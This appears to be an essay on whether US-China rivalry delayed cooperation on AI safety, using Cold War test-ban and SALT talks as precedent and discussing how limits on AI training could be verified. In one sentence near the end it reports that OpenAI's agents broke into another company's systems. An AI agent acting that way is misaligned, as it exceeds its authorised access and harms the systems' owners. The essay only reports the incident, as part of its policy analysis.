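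A harder case arose in December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages. The US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Each gave up some of the prestige of publishing first, while both were advertising their models' mathematical discoveries.

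Their cooperation did not include China. Chinese banks may depend on the same mathematics, and a Chinese lab could find the same weaknesses. But a warning to Beijing would also tell Chinese intelligence where to look, and American spies may want to use the weaknesses themselves. These obstacles come from the rivalry itself, and friendlier speeches would not remove them.

### How declared enemies agreed in the Cold War

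The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958 but soon disagreed over inspections. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, but Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, would accept only three.

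The negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests out. Each country could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from a distance, without anyone's permission. With this narrower scope, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks that July. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders nine months before, and people in many countries feared radioactive fallout. The treaty reduced the fallout but did not end the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963, all underground, than it had before.

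The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were supposed to start in 1968, but Washington postponed them when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Rivalry delayed the talks by about a year, until November 1969. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements in May 1972, less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using.

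By then the Soviets had caught up in missiles, so a freeze would not leave them permanently behind. Both countries also had satellites that could count silos and missile submarines, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. The agreements limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both countries then added thousands of warheads.

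These cases suggest that enemies can make agreements without trusting each other if the subject is narrow and each can check the other. Friendlier language may still have helped. In June 1963 John Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev, who liked the speech, let Soviet newspapers print it. The two governments agreed on a treaty six weeks later. But the speech also announced the negotiations, so nobody can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the decision to negotiate.

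China is behind in AI, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1963 than in 1972, and it is suspicious of any freeze. Americans are suspicious of China in turn. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is really uninterested in AGI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a pattern in which Beijing uses its weaker position to win concessions, and gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example.

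### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

Satellites can't detect an AI model, but training the largest ones requires tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much power as a city. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking such training could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements was. That preparation, which includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing commercial secrets, is unfinished.

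In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's record of the training. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of examining every one. If a forbidden training run used 1 percent of a country's chips, they would have a 37 percent chance of missing it after checking 100 chips (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 5 percent chance after checking 300.

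The calculation assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips. Smuggling has made that a poor assumption for China, and even a complete register would cover only chips that can save such snapshots. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount falls threefold every year, which is faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb ever fell, then after three years a developer could match a run at the legal limit with one 27 times smaller and much easier to hide.

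A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is even harder to check, because a weapon that needs human approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software. An inspector who took a drone apart could not tell whether a person would approve its next strike. The table compares how easily a rival could check four kinds of promise and whether a government would have its own reasons to keep them.

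| Promise | Can a rival check it? | Would a government keep it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Partly, if the damage crosses borders | Often, but not if the incident exposes a weakness |
| Keep people in charge of nuclear weapons | No | Probably, since an accident could destroy it too |
| Keep people involved in all major military action | Hardly | Not if faster machines would win battles |
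| Limit the largest training runs | Partly, by tracking chips and electricity | No, if it expects the other side to cheat |

So far the United States and China have agreed only to the kinds of promise in the first two rows and, if Bessent is right, the third. A limit on training would come closest to what Dario Amodei wants from his third step.

### Did the rivalry delay the talks or not?

AI changed a great deal during the delay between official talks. OpenAI had released GPT-4o the day before the Geneva talks, and by the time officials met again, its agents had broken into another company's systems. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went so long without official talks. Trump's remark about guardrails and Mehta's account of opinion in Washington support the view that fear of losing the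 race was one reason for the delay.

But rivalry was intense both before and after the gap in the talks. Biden's officials started the talks even though they had imposed the chip controls. Trump's officials, who were more willing to sell China chips, let the talks lapse. They were willing to deal with Beijing on other issues, and in 2025 they negotiated for months about tariffs and fentanyl. The best explanation for the lull is that Trump's officials did not take the dangers of AI very seriously until Mythos, and that the Chinese had not been in a hurry either. Sullivan says Beijing's sense of urgency has since grown.

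Rivalry probably meant that the two governments had to be more alarmed before they would cooperate. It has also limited what they can agree on, since none of their promises so far requires either country to build less or to build more slowly. These more modest claims are easier to defend than the claim that naming China prevented cooperation.

Records from 2025 could show whether naming China as the rival prevented cooperation. If American officials turned down talks because they thought an agreement would help China catch up, the rivalry delayed cooperation. If they hardly discussed the matter, or rejected similar proposals from allies for the same reasons, indifference to AI risk explains more of the delay. Chinese records would show whether officials cited the AI Action Plan when they rejected safety rules, or would have rejected them anyway.

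The incident channel will provide evidence sooner. A government that used it to report an embarrassing accident in one of its own labs would show that rivals can share bad news during a race. If American or Chinese officials kept such an accident quiet because the other side might exploit it, rivalry would have prevented cooperation despite the channel.
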